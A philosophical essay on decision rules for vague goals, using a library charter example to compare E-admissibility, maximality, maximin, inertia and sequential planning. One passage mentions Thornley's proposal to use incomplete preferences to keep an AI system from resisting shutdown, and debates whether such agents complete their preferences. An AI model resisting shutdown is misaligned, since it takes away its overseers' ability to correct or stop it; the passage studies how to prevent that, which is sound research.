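Maximality lets different members support x against different rivals. For example, u2 supports C against A, and u1 supports C against B. E-admissibility requires one member to support x against every rival. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, a 2018 review, therefore suggests finding the maximal options first and then testing each for E-admissibility.

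*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. Three of the bets are E-admissible. Maximality also permits a fourth, which pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. This bet is not the best at any probability in the range, but no other single bet beats it at every probability, and maximin selects it. Like C, it is a safe compromise that some rules reject and others require.

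Troffaes also notes that E-admissibility and maximality never permit more options when the set gets smaller. If a member of the smaller set ranks an option best, that member is also in the larger set. If every member of the larger set ranks an alternative above an option, so does every member of the smaller set. Partial sharpening therefore cannot make a forbidden option permissible under either rule, as long as the menu stays the same. Under maximin it can. In the earlier example with three members, the library following maximin switched from P to Q when u3 was dropped. E-admissibility permits both P and Q before and after u3 is dropped.

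### Ties and near-ties

Self-endorsement allows ties, and the proof that every sharpening is maximal relies on a strict notion of dominance. Suppose the library could follow A while letting students use an empty storeroom. This policy, A′, produces the same number of loans as A, plus 30,000 hours of study, for a score of (10, 3). A and A′ tie for best by u1, so a u1-maximiser may take either. If it takes A, the library gives up 30,000 hours of study and gains no loans.

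A′ does not dominate A in the sense used so far, because u1 does not rank it strictly higher. But A′ *weakly dominates* A, meaning that every member ranks A′ at least as high as A and at least one member, here u2, ranks it higher. If we define maximality by weak dominance, A is still E-admissible but no longer maximal, so the proof above fails. Schervish and colleagues note that Walley's version of maximality excludes weakly dominated options in the belief setting.

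Bradley gives a similar case in which someone can bet, for the same prize, either that a coin of unknown bias will land heads on one toss or that it will land heads on ten tosses in a row. If the coin always lands heads, or never does, the bets are equally good. For any other bias, the bet on one toss is better. The bet on ten heads is E-admissible because it ties for best in the two extreme cases, but nobody has a reason to take it.

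Bradley's remedy is to find the E-admissible options first and then remove any that another E-admissible option weakly dominates. If the menu is finite, this always leaves at least one option. If y weakly dominates x and some member ranks x best, that member must also rank y best, so y is E-admissible too. For the library, the remedy removes A and keeps A′.

The trustees can apply the remedy by directing the successor to maximise loans and to break ties by hours of study. Strictly speaking, this is not a sharpening, because the successor still uses u2 to break ties. The trustees don't need the tie-break if u1 has a single best policy, since every other policy then scores lower by u1 and cannot weakly dominate it.

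A near-tie is harder to deal with. Suppose one policy scores (10.01, 0) and another scores (10, 9). The u1-maximiser chooses the first, gaining 100 loans and losing 90,000 hours of study. A tie-breaking clause doesn't prevent this, because there is no tie. E-admissibility and maximality both permit the choice, since u1 ranks that policy best. Bradley raises the same problem with a bet on ten heads that also pays a tiny sum whatever happens, and regards it as a real weakness of the permissive rules. Minimax regret avoids the problem by choosing the second policy, whose greatest regret is 0.01, compared with 9 for the first.

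### The cautious rules and the choice of units

Maximin and minimax regret give the trustees a reason to reject both sharpenings, and C looks like a sensible way to run a library. But both rules compare u1 scores with u2 scores, so their results depend on how the two functions are scaled, as does the result of the equal-weight average.

Suppose students also spend 100,000 hours a year studying in the courtyard, whatever the library does. If u2 counts these hours, every policy gains 10 points by u2. A now scores (10, 10), B scores (0, 20) and C scores (7, 17). The lowest scores are 10, 0 and 7, so maximin selects A, although the only change is that u2 now counts hours that no decision can affect.

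This does not affect minimax regret, because the added 10 points cancel when we subtract one score from another. But a change of unit can affect it. If u1 counts loans in units of 2,500 instead of 10,000, A scores (40, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (28, 7). C now falls 12 short of A by u1, while A still falls only 10 short of B by u2, so minimax regret selects A.

This problem does not arise in research on uncertain beliefs, because all the probability functions apply to the same payoffs on a single utility scale. A worst case of £5 is lower than a worst case of £7 whichever functions produce them. It is much less clear what it means for 7 units of lending to equal 7 units of study. The trustees could set each scale so that the best available option scores 10 and the worst 0, as in the original table, but then adding an option to the menu might change the scale and reverse a choice between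 two others.

E-admissibility, maximality and the supervaluationist rule avoid the difficulty because they depend only on how each member ranks the options, which no change of unit or zero point affects. This is a strong argument for the permissive rules when the set represents a vague goal, even for someone who would prefer maximin when the set represents uncertain beliefs. A defender of the cautious rules would first have to show that the goal itself fixes a rate of exchange between loans and study, and a goal that did so would be less vague than it seemed.

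### What an indeterminate verdict leaves open

Rinard's rule rejects the same options as E-admissibility, because it counts an option as determinately impermissible exactly when no member ranks it best. The two rules disagree about the remaining options, which E-admissibility permits outright. On Rinard's view, it is neither determinately permissible nor determinately impermissible for the trustees to choose A.

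This verdict fits the model of vagueness closely. If the phrase "serve readers well" does not settle whether A is better than B, we would expect it not to settle whether choosing A is permissible. Rinard argues that decision theorists have overlooked this view because they assume every act must be either permissible or impermissible.

The trustees still have to choose. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* treats this as a separate challenge, because a theory should be able to guide people even when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) develops an answer using the case of Alpha, who cares only about his own future. Alpha is about to enter a machine from which a person called Omega will emerge, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that would cost him a little now and make Omega rich.

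| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

Investing is better if Alpha is Omega, and refusing is better if he is not. If Alpha had a one-half chance of surviving, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and refusing would have −40. But his survival is indeterminate, and indeterminacy does not give us a probability to use. Williams considers a rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, on which an act is permissible if and only if it is best according to at least one of the belief-desire pairs that represent the agent's state of mind. Under Caprice, Alpha may either invest or refuse. Caprice is in effect E-admissibility, although Williams adds a rule about how to pick between permissible acts.

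Caprice clearly permits the library to become either maximiser, and Rinard's rule does not. One member's endorsement is enough for permission under Caprice, so a member's self-endorsement proves that sharpening to it is permissible. Rinard's rule makes an option determinately permissible only if all members rank it best, in which case the goal's vagueness did not affect the choice.

### Whether one member is enough

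E-admissibility permits the library's trustees to choose C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but, oddly, not when all three options are available. C is permissible against A because u2 ranks it above A, and against B because u1 ranks it above B. Bradley calls the principle that this pattern violates *union consistency* and counts the violation against E-admissibility. Maximality satisfies the principle, since it excludes an option only when a single alternative dominates it.

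Whether this is a defect depends partly on what the members of the set are. If they are possible meanings of the goal, the objection to C makes sense, because C is not the best choice on any of them and a different one supports it in each comparison. If the set only represents the trustees' incomplete preferences, C is harder to object to, because they prefer neither A nor B to it. The earlier dispute about whether indeterminacy is vagueness therefore affects which permissive rule we should use, although both rules permit all the sharpenings.

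Levi proposed using the worst case as a tie-breaker among E-admissible options. With all three successors available, this does not rule out sharpening, because A and B both have a lowest score of 0. If B is unavailable, however, A and C are both E-admissible, and the tie-breaker selects C. Removing B from the menu therefore makes A impermissible. Bradley objects that combinations of this kind violate *contraction consistency*, which requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed. The tie-breaker also brings back the problem with units.

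A more serious objection concerns sequences of choices. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses an argument of this kind to defend the claim that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a hypothesis receives two offers in quick succession. One bet loses 10 if the hypothesis is true and wins 15 if it is false. The other wins 15 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5. But for each bet, some admissible probabilities favour refusing it, so a permissive rule that considers one offer at a time lets the person refuse both.

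The library could do the same. Suppose a donor offers money for desks on conditions that change the library's score by −10 on u1 and 15 on u2, and a week later another donor offers a change of 15 on u1 and −10 on u2. Refusing the money for desks is best by u1, and refusing the other donation is best by u2. If the trustees refuse both, they end up 5 points worse off by both measures than if they had accepted both, so the pair of refusals is not best by any member.

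None of this amounts to a guaranteed loss. Schervish and colleagues prove that the bets maximin, maximality or E-admissibility require someone to accept over doing nothing can never combine into a sure loss. In Elga's case the person misses a sure gain, which is still bad, though less embarrassing than paying to end up where one started.

One reply is that a rule should apply to whole plans. Refusing both donations is then impermissible, since accepting both dominates it. Three theories that Bradley discusses in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) reach this result in different ways. In Sarah Moss's theory, the agent identifies with one member of the set and usually keeps to it from one offer to the next. In Rohan Sud's, the agent looks ahead and, where possible, avoids any act that could form part of an inadmissible sequence. Rinard holds that refusing both is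 determinately impermissible, even though it is indeterminate whether each refusal is permissible.

Bradley argues that these theories forbid reasonable choices. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and against red than against blue, because they know the chances for red. The first preference requires that red be more probable than blue, and the second that blue be more probable than red, so no single probability function supports both. If the two choices come one after the other, a theory that requires one function to support the whole sequence cannot justify them.

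Trustees who like policies that score the same by both u1 and u2 have a similar taste for certainty. The three theories may forbid them to act on it, which is a drawback of fixing the problem with sequences. This doesn't affect whether the trustees may sharpen, because a u1-maximiser refuses the money for desks and accepts the other donation, which is the plan u1 ranks best.

### The charge that almost everything is permissible

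In August 2026, the effective altruism movement's online forum held a debate about an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni. *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026) collects the essays. DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do good impartially cannot foresee most of the consequences of their actions. He says they should represent their beliefs by a set of probability functions and prefer one action to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected value. This condition is almost never met on questions about the far future, so impartial altruism almost never supports a preference.

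Many critics took this conclusion as evidence against maximality, because a rule that permits almost everything is little use to someone who has to act. In the library's original table, which has only two members, maximality permits every policy except D, four of the five. More members make the problem worse. If ten members ranked two options independently and at random, the chance that all ten would prefer a particular one of them would be 1 in 1,024.

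But the members of an admissible set are not independent, because they must all respect what the goal already settles. How much maximality permits depends on how much the goal settles, and a library's goal probably settles far more than our knowledge of the distant future does. So the charge is weaker against ordinary vague goals than against DiGiovanni's use of the rule.

Another reply is that the critics are objecting to imprecise beliefs, not to the decision rule. In a discussion thread called *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant makes this reply to another, who says that a forecaster who gives a probability of 10 to 40 percent should have settled on a single number or explained what the probability depends on. With nothing else to go on, the second participant would take the midpoint, 25 percent. The analogous demand on the trustees would be to name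 a rate of exchange between loans and study. They might name one to get on with things, but the goal does not contain one.

The reply does not remove every problem with maximality. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) describes a competition entry in which Magnus Vinding objects that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. If 99 members of the set prefer one policy and one member slightly prefers another, there is no unanimous preference, but removing that one member creates one. This is awkward for a vague goal, since it may itself be vague which precisifications are admissible.

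Vinding prefers to treat preferability as a matter of degree. One of the proposed measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' score ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. C scores 7 by both members, so its midpoint is 7 and its half-width is 0. A ranges from 0 to 10, so its midpoint is 5 and its half-width is 5. C is then preferable to A to degree (7 − 5)/(0 + 5) = 0.4.

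Andreas Mogensen, one of the judges, finds the objections important but doubts that the alternative answers the same question, since "should we weakly prefer this option?" seems to need a yes or no answer. For vague goals, the result also depends on the choice of units. With only two members, the midpoint of an option's range is its equal-weight average, so tripling the numbers for loans again puts A ahead of C.

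The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, argues that maximality permits options which its own supporters should reject. Suppose the trustees can choose only A, B or D, and D scores 4 by both u1 and u2. Neither A nor B dominates D, so D is maximal. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 by both u1 and u2, which is better than D. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options if people can randomise among all their options and the set of probability functions is convex and closed. This result goes back to Walley.

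Thornley concludes that agents should avoid actions that no member ranks best and look for actions that some member ranks uniquely best. For the library, that would mean choosing A or B, since neither u1 nor u2 ranks C best. But the argument about coin tosses does not rule out C, because no lottery between A and B dominates it. If the library chooses A with probability t and B otherwise, it scores 10t by u1 and 10(1 − t) by u2. These scores add up to 10, so they can't both be above 7. Walley's result does not apply to U itself, because U contains u1 and u2 but not their averages. Rejecting C therefore requires a further argument that being ranked best by some member matters more than being undominated.

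Jesse Clifton, another judge, questions whether people must prefer the lottery to an option like D. The lottery is better before the toss, but after it the library has either A or B, and neither dominates D. Clifton also gives little weight to the fact that some member ranks an action uniquely best. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI lab might be uniquely best by one probability function and terrible by another, by which leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development would be better. Clifton calls this a very thin form of support and would not let it override other plausible moral views. The u1-maximiser has this kind of support, since it scores 10 by u1 and nothing by u2. The permissive rules allow the trustees to choose it because those rules disregard its low score by u2.

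## Whether keeping the goal vague is still permissible

If the trustees leave the charter vague, the library follows policy C, which scores 7 on both u1 and u2. But the policy that maximises u1 scores 10 on u1, and the policy that maximises u2 scores 10 on u2, so on each function, sharpening the goal to that function scores higher than leaving it vague. Self-endorsement therefore seems to count against having a vague goal at all.

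Whether these endorsements make staying vague wrong depends on the decision rule. The vague library has the same scores as the maximiser of the equal-weight average, so it gets the same verdicts. E-admissibility forbids staying at (7, 7) because neither member ranks it best, while maximality permits it because no single sharpening is better according to both. Forbidding the old charter is more serious than forbidding a new one, which the trustees could turn down by keeping what they have. If E-admissibility forbids the old charter, they have to change the library's goal even though nothing has gone wrong.

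If the two conditions behind self-endorsement hold, staying vague is E-admissible exactly when the vague library already follows a policy that some member ranks best. A library with the same vague charter that had drifted into policy A could stay vague, because u1 ranks A best. So E-admissibility rules out the compromise, regardless of how the charter is worded.

### Some sharpening is better, but none in particular

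The threat to the vague goal depends on the order of two quantifiers.

- For every member u of U, there is a sharpening s such that u(s) > u(staying vague).
- There is a sharpening s such that, for every member u of U, u(s) > u(staying vague).

The first statement is true of the library and the second is false. On a supervaluationist view, "some sharpening is better than staying vague" is therefore true on every precisification. "Sharpening to u1 is better than staying vague" is true on u1 and false on u2, and the reverse holds for sharpening to u2. Fine's invented word "nice" works the same way. There is a smallest nice number wherever we draw the boundary, but no particular number is the smallest on every precisification.

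On Rinard's rule, it is determinately impermissible to stay and indeterminate where to go. This puts the trustees in an awkward position, and the first statement may not give them a reason to leave. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can prescribe any of three drugs. One of the first two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third would relieve the illness without curing it. The doctor should prescribe the third drug, despite knowing that one of the others is better.

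A defender of E-admissibility can answer that the third drug has the highest expected value by the doctor's own probabilities, whereas the library's goal includes no weights for loans and study. This difference is real, but it means that "never the best" implies "impermissible" only with a further premise about how to combine the members, and the supervaluationist statement does not contain one.

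### Choosing how to choose

A library's trustees cannot foresee every decision they will have to make. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) studies this situation for people whose beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions. Someone who does not yet know which decision they will face adopts a *picking strategy*, which selects one option from every decision problem that might arise, like instructions for a stockbroker. In each problem, the strategy is worth as much as the option it picks. A decision theory can then be used to evaluate picking strategies, including those that pick only options the theory permits.

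Some theories of rational choice forbid every strategy that follows their advice. David Lewis compared this kind of predicament to a consumer magazine that recommends a rival and rates itself unacceptable. Pettigrew and colleagues (*Theory and Decision*, online October 2025) argue that no such theory can be correct, because it must be permissible to choose as the true theory directs. They set aside cases where a person's way of choosing changes the problems they will face, as the library's charter did with the museum.

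An example about goals makes their results easier to follow. Suppose the library currently scores (4, 4), and next year the town council will make it a single offer. With probability one half, the council will offer to fill the building with shelves, which would change the score to (10, 0). Otherwise, the council will offer to fill the building with desks, which would change the score to (0, 10). The trustees must leave instructions for the librarian before they know which offer will come.

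| Instructions | Expected u1 | Expected u2 | Ranked best by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shelves, refuse desks | 7 | 2 | u1 |
| Accept desks, refuse shelves | 2 | 7 | u2 |
| Accept whichever comes | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Refuse whichever comes | 4 | 4 | Neither |

Once an offer arrives, E-admissibility and maximality both permit the librarian to accept or refuse it, because u1 and u2 disagree. Maximin requires refusing, since the lowest score is 4 for refusing and 0 for accepting. Applied to the instructions, however, maximin selects "accept whichever comes", whose lowest score is 5. So it forbids the only instructions that match what it requires once an offer arrives. Pettigrew and colleagues show the same thing with bets on an urn of red, black and yellow balls. Maximin requires a pair of choices that averages £5 whatever the colour, and forbids a pair that averages £6.

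The permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality, do better because each permits at least one strategy that follows its own advice. Let P be a person's set of probability functions over states of the world, p a member of P, and μ a probability function over decision problems. If the person's overall beliefs include the combination of p and μ, then by Proposition 3.4 a strategy that always maximises expected utility by p follows the advice of E-admissibility and is itself E-admissible. The analogous result holds for maximality.

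But E-admissibility does forbid much of it. Proposition 3.5 assumes that every function in the person's overall beliefs treats the state of the world as independent of which problem arises. A strategy is then E-admissible if and only if there is a single p, combined in those beliefs with some μ, under which the strategy maximises expected utility in every problem outside a set of μ-probability zero. In the library's case, only the first two sets of instructions qualify. Refusing shelves is optimal under u2 and refusing desks is optimal under u1, but no single member makes both refusals optimal.

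Pettigrew and colleagues say that E-admissibility places a value on coordination. This is coordination between possibilities, not times, since only one offer will come. They allow that one might doubt whether it has any value. The example suggests that it sometimes does, because "refuse whichever comes" scores lower by both measures than "accept whichever comes". The doubt seems more reasonable about the ban on accepting whichever comes, because each of the two sets of instructions that E-admissibility permits scores only 2 by one of the members.

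### Picking at random

The librarian cannot always make a vague goal permissible by tossing a coin whenever it leaves a choice open. Pettigrew and colleagues call a randomised strategy *regular* for a rule if it gives some chance to every option the rule does not reject and no chance to any other. By Proposition 4.7, E-admissibility forbids every regular strategy for E-admissibility if two conditions hold. The agent must have been able to adopt an expected-utility strategy instead, and each function in the set must give some probability to problems where the rule leaves open an option which that function rejects. In the council example, a coin toss averages (4.5, 4.5), which is worse by both members' standards than accepting whichever offer comes.

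With only two members, this can happen even when the trustees know which decision they face. If they must choose between A and B, a coin toss scores (5, 5), but u1 ranks A above the toss and u2 ranks B above it. Adding the equal-weight average to the set removes the problem, because A, B and the coin toss then tie for best under that function, at 5 each.

In the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) gives a case where the whole range of functions agrees. Someone will have the chance to buy, for an unknown price between £0 and £10, a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins. Every price is equally likely. Suppose their probabilities for a win run from 0.3 to 0.7, so that neither permissive rule settles what to do at prices between £3 and £7. They could toss a coin in that range, or act on the midpoint and buy whenever the price is below £5. If r is the probability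 of a win, the expected gain from using the midpoint instead of the coin is

(1/10) × [½(20r − 8) + ½(12 − 20r)] = 0.2.

The first term covers prices from £3 to £5 and the second covers prices from £5 to £7. Since r cancels, the midpoint is worth 20 pence more under every function in the range. The same calculation works for a vague goal whose members give loans a weight from 0.3 to 0.7 and study the remaining weight, if the library can accept projects that score 10 − t on loans and −t on study for an unknown t.

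It is harder to determine which strategies maximality permits, because maximality forbids a strategy only when every function ranks the same alternative above it. Proposition 4.10 therefore also assumes that the person has a single probability function over decision problems and that, by any probability function over states, the chance of meeting a problem in which two options tie for best is zero. By the proposition, maximality then permits only strategies that almost surely maximise expected utility by some p in P.

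The proof uses the statistician Abraham Wald's theorem that if a strategy does not maximise expected utility by any probability function, some other strategy does better in every state of the world. So a permissible strategy maximises expected utility by some probability function, but that function need not belong to P. The council example has the same structure. "Accept whichever comes" averages 5 when u1 and u2 are weighted equally, and the alternatives average 4.5 or 4. An alternative that was better by both u1 and u2 would have a higher average, so maximality permits accepting whichever offer comes, although neither member ranks it best.

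### From beliefs to goals

Propositions 3.4 and 3.5 carry over to sets of utility functions with little change. Under any utility function u in the set, a strategy's score is the average of u's scores for the options it picks, weighted by the probabilities of the problems. This score is as high as possible exactly when the strategy picks a u-best option in every problem with nonzero probability. The proof considers one function at a time, so it does not matter whether the functions differ in their probabilities or their utilities. The independence assumption becomes the requirement that the charter mean the same thing whichever offer arrives. Proposition 4.7 carries over too, as long as for each u there is some chance of a problem where the rule permits an option that is not u-best.

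If U is finite, we can apply Proposition 4.10 by replacing the states of the world in Wald's theorem with the members of U. "Better in every state" then becomes unanimous preference, and a probability function over states becomes a set of weights on the members. If ties have probability zero under all such weights, maximality permits only strategies that maximise some weighted average of the members. The weights may all fall on one member, as in a sharpening, or be spread over several. This result doesn't settle whether an average over several members is itself a way of making the goal precise.

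A library that maximises the equal-weight average and one that follows maximin both pick C from the original menu. The averaging library then accepts whichever offer the council makes and scores 5 by both measures, while the maximin library refuses either offer and scores 4 by both. Maximality therefore lets the trustees keep a vague charter, but if their future decisions are varied enough, the library has to settle the open cases as though it had fixed weights. Different units lead to different weights, but any fixed positive weights keep the library from adopting a strategy that another strategy beats by both measures.

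It is debatable whether such a library still has a vague goal. Pettigrew and colleagues think that a person in the corresponding position still has vague beliefs and only acts as if one probability function were correct, since they go on finding options incomparable, which nobody with a single probability function would do. Pettigrew compares sticking to a strategy in this way to permissivism, the view that a person may reasonably hold any one of several precise states of belief. For the library, this would mean that u1 and u2 are both acceptable goals and it has in practice adopted one. The trustees can reply that they recognise a preference gap each time and have merely made a habit of closing it the same way. They would describe the options differently in the two cases, but the library would act the same way.

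### A successor with no fixed probabilities

A defender of vagueness might refuse to assign probabilities to what the vague library will do. Pettigrew and colleagues model this with an *imprecise picking strategy*, a set of picking strategies. Suppose the vague library will act either as the u1-maximiser or as the u2-maximiser, and nobody can say how likely each is. We represent staying vague by the set {(10, 0), (0, 10)}.

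To judge the set, we need to know when a function ranks one set of strategies above another. The first criterion requires every strategy in the better set to beat every strategy in the worse one. By u1, sharpening to u1 does not rank above staying vague on this criterion, because it only ties with (10, 0). The criterion is so demanding that it rules out very few sets. The second criterion requires every strategy in the better set to do at least as well as every strategy in the worse set, and some strategy in the worse set to do worse than every strategy in the better set. By u1, sharpening to u1 ranks above staying vague on this criterion, since it ties with (10, 0) and beats (0, 10). By u2, sharpening to u2 likewise ranks above staying vague.

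So E-admissibility again forbids staying vague. Maximality again permits it because no sharpening is ranked above the set by both members, since u2 gives the u1-maximiser 0. Pettigrew and colleagues accept this as a way out for maximality but not for E-admissibility. They also point out that it is hard to see how anyone would carry out an imprecise strategy. One could toss a coin of unknown bias, but the defence would fail if one learned enough about the coin to assign a definite probability to heads.

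Vagueness would be much easier to defend if each member scored the vague library by the best option its charter permits. The score would then be (10, 10), since the charter permits both A and B, and staying vague would look at least as good as either sharpening by both measures. Pettigrew and colleagues reject this scoring because it would always favour the rule that forbids nothing. It also counts the benefits of two policies when the library can follow only one.

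### Inertia

The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, combines incomplete preferences with an assumption of inertia, under which a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. For a set of utility functions, this means leaving the status quo only when every function in the set ranks the alternative higher. If the status quo is the vague library at (7, 7), neither sharpening meets this condition, so inertia requires the trustees to keep the goal vague rather than merely permitting it.

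An inertial library also can't end up worse off by any member after a series of moves, because each move must be an improvement by every member. Maximality, applied to one choice at a time, permits a move from C to A, because u1 ranks A higher, and then a move from A to D, because u2 ranks D higher. Together these moves take the library from (7, 7) to (4, 4), which is worse by both members. Inertia blocks the first move.

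Still, inertia favours the existing goal, whether or not that goal is vague. If the library had been following A for years, the rule would forbid a change to C, just as it now forbids a change from C to A. The rule therefore can't depend on which of the two is better. *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of Bewley's paper, aims to make the inertia assumption precise and to show that it is rational. Bewley thinks rational people should serve the preferences they have, but that not every choice has to express a preference. On this view, the status quo settles a choice that preferences leave open, and there is no better option for the rule to identify. *Choices without preferences* (2025) similarly uses incomplete preferences to explain several habits that psychologists usually count as anomalies, including people's tendency to keep the status quo and to overvalue what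 they already own.

### Making the goal precise by lottery

The argument that incomplete preferences give an agent reason to complete them is based on a disadvantage of inertia. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. John scores pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David scores anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. They swap their current pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. So John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

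Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy equally often, and average 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, and the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. If the pepperoni offer is three times as common as the anchovy offer, David would lose too much anchovy by always giving up his veto. They can then use a random device so that he gives it up with probability one third. Anchovy then turns up as often as it did with the vetoes, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom.

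Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case with three options in which the agent prefers one to another and has a preference gap between the third and each of them. They add the missing preferences at random, with probabilities that leave the frequency of the third option unchanged. The net effect is to shift probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one. The library is one such case, since it prefers C to D and has a gap between A and each of them.

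The new ranking in the pizza example puts pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. This is neither John's ranking nor David's, so the agreement makes the committee's preferences more complete without sharpening them to either member's. We can test the argument on sharpenings by letting the trustees toss a fair coin between the u1-maximiser and the u2-maximiser, which gives an expected score of (5, 5). Both members prefer this to a vague library that scores (4, 4), but not to one that scores (7, 7).

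A biased coin does not help at (7, 7) either, because the two expected scores of any such lottery add up to 10. A lottery can therefore beat a vague library at (x, y) by both measures only if x + y < 10. At (4, 4), a lottery does so if it picks the u1-maximiser with a probability strictly between 40 and 60 percent.

| Rule | Stay at (7, 7), lotteries available | Stay at (4, 4), no lotteries | Stay at (4, 4), lotteries available |
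|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Maximality | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Maximin | Required | Required | Impermissible |
| Inertia | Required | Required | The trustees may leave by lottery |

The argument from lotteries is therefore an argument against a vague library that runs badly. A library at (4, 4) might have got there by inertia, if it started with policy D and the only changes proposed were A and B. Inertia also makes it difficult for the trustees to benefit from the lottery, because they lose their reason to follow it once the coin lands. If the coin selects the u1-maximiser, they are comparing (10, 0) with (4, 4), and u2 ranks the status quo higher, so they have to bind themselves to the result before the toss.

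Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other limits. Their committee ignores the future when voting on each swap but considers it when signing the agreement, which is odd for a single agent. This makes more sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, sets the agent's preferences in advance. And if John and David disagree about how often each offer will come, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though they could perhaps fix the agreement with side bets.

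### Planning ahead with a vague goal

Wentworth and Lorell were responding to Elliott Thornley, who wrote the prize-winning essay on maximality. Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep an AI system from resisting shutdown, and the proposal would have a serious problem if such a system tended to complete its preferences. Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one decision rule, the veto. Under another, which Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, the agent rejects a sequence of choices if some other available sequence is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. It then picks freely among the rest. This rule differs from the Caprice described by Williams and amounts to maximality for whole plans, with weak dominance.

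Suppose the library is at D and can reach C only through A. The veto blocks the move to A, so the library stays at (4, 4). Under Thornley's rule, the trustees look ahead, see that the route ends at (7, 7), and take it. The library gets the benefit of the agreement without completing its preferences.

If the trustees do not look ahead, they may miss C. But then they don't know what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to rewrite the charter. Wentworth answered that an agent might look ahead without knowing which choices it will get. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain route as a lottery over where it ends and applying the rule to lotteries. If reaching A gives only some chance of a later move to C, the trustees compare D with a mixture of A and C, and they may well have a preference gap between D and that mixture too.

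Even for a designer with foresight, it isn't always useful to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. In one future, choosing B leads to an improved version of A, and in another, choosing A leads to an improved version of B. If the two futures are equally likely, an agent that always picks A misses an improvement half the time, and so does one that always picks B or tosses a coin. Completing the preferences helps only if one future is more likely. If the first future has a 60 percent chance, always choosing B reduces the chance of missing an improvement to 40 percent, and only foresight can bring it lower.

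In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves results of this kind for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that no other such plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. An agent that follows this rule and reconsiders its plans at every step never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that follows the rule by working backwards from its final choices has the same guarantee without that condition. Ordinary maximality is not enough for the agent that works backwards, because the rule compares options locally and can miss a better plan.

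Petersen also examines whether a long series of choices might gradually complete the agent's preferences. This does not happen if the agent discovers new decisions but no new outcomes. If it discovers new outcomes, it may have to choose a particular one of two options it cannot compare, because the other is worse than something it gave up earlier. To bound how far this can go, Petersen divides the outcomes into groups whose members are all comparable with each other but not with members of other groups. The agent can always still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. The library's five policies form four groups, {A}, {B}, {F} and {C, D}, so at least four policies remain open.

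However, adding a single policy can break the division into groups. A new policy that scores (11, 5) is better than both A and D on both measures, so it is comparable with each of them, although A and D are not comparable with each other. Such cases will be common when a vague goal ranks many policies, and this bound then does not apply. Another of Petersen's results requires only that preferences be transitive. Under that result, the choice among options that the agent cannot compare stays open as long as no outcome it has come across is strictly better than any of them.

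In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling", where trammelling is the gradual completion of preferences. The agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answers that following a plan does not reveal a preference for it. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the water. We can then predict where it will end up, but it might go for the hay if it had the same choice again.

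Both seem right about different things. Petersen's test is a good way to tell whether the library still has a vague goal, because trustees who could have chosen otherwise have not changed what they count as serving readers well. Wentworth's description is more useful for predicting how the library will treat its readers this year, because a library with a vague goal that has settled on plan A gives them no desks, just as the u1-maximiser does.

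Thornley also concedes that an agent that prefers x to y has reason to protect that preference, since it might otherwise choose y later, while an agent with a preference gap between x and y has no such reason. If the second agent came to prefer x, it would choose x, which it does not now regard as worse than y. The philosopher Tim L. Williamson argues that filling one gap can lead to bad choices elsewhere, so agents will often want to keep their gaps, but Thornley was not convinced by the short version of this argument. For the library at (7, 7), sharpening to u1 is better according to u1 and worse according to u2, so the members agree neither on keeping the goal vague nor on giving it up.

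### Keeping options open

A more direct reason for the trustees to stay vague might be that they can still sharpen the goal later. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert, in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017), study people who follow a rule of "Cautious Deferral", leaving their options open when in doubt. In their model, a person chooses between menus now and picks an item from the chosen menu later. The choices between menus reveal a complete ranking of them, but the preferences behind that ranking may be incomplete.

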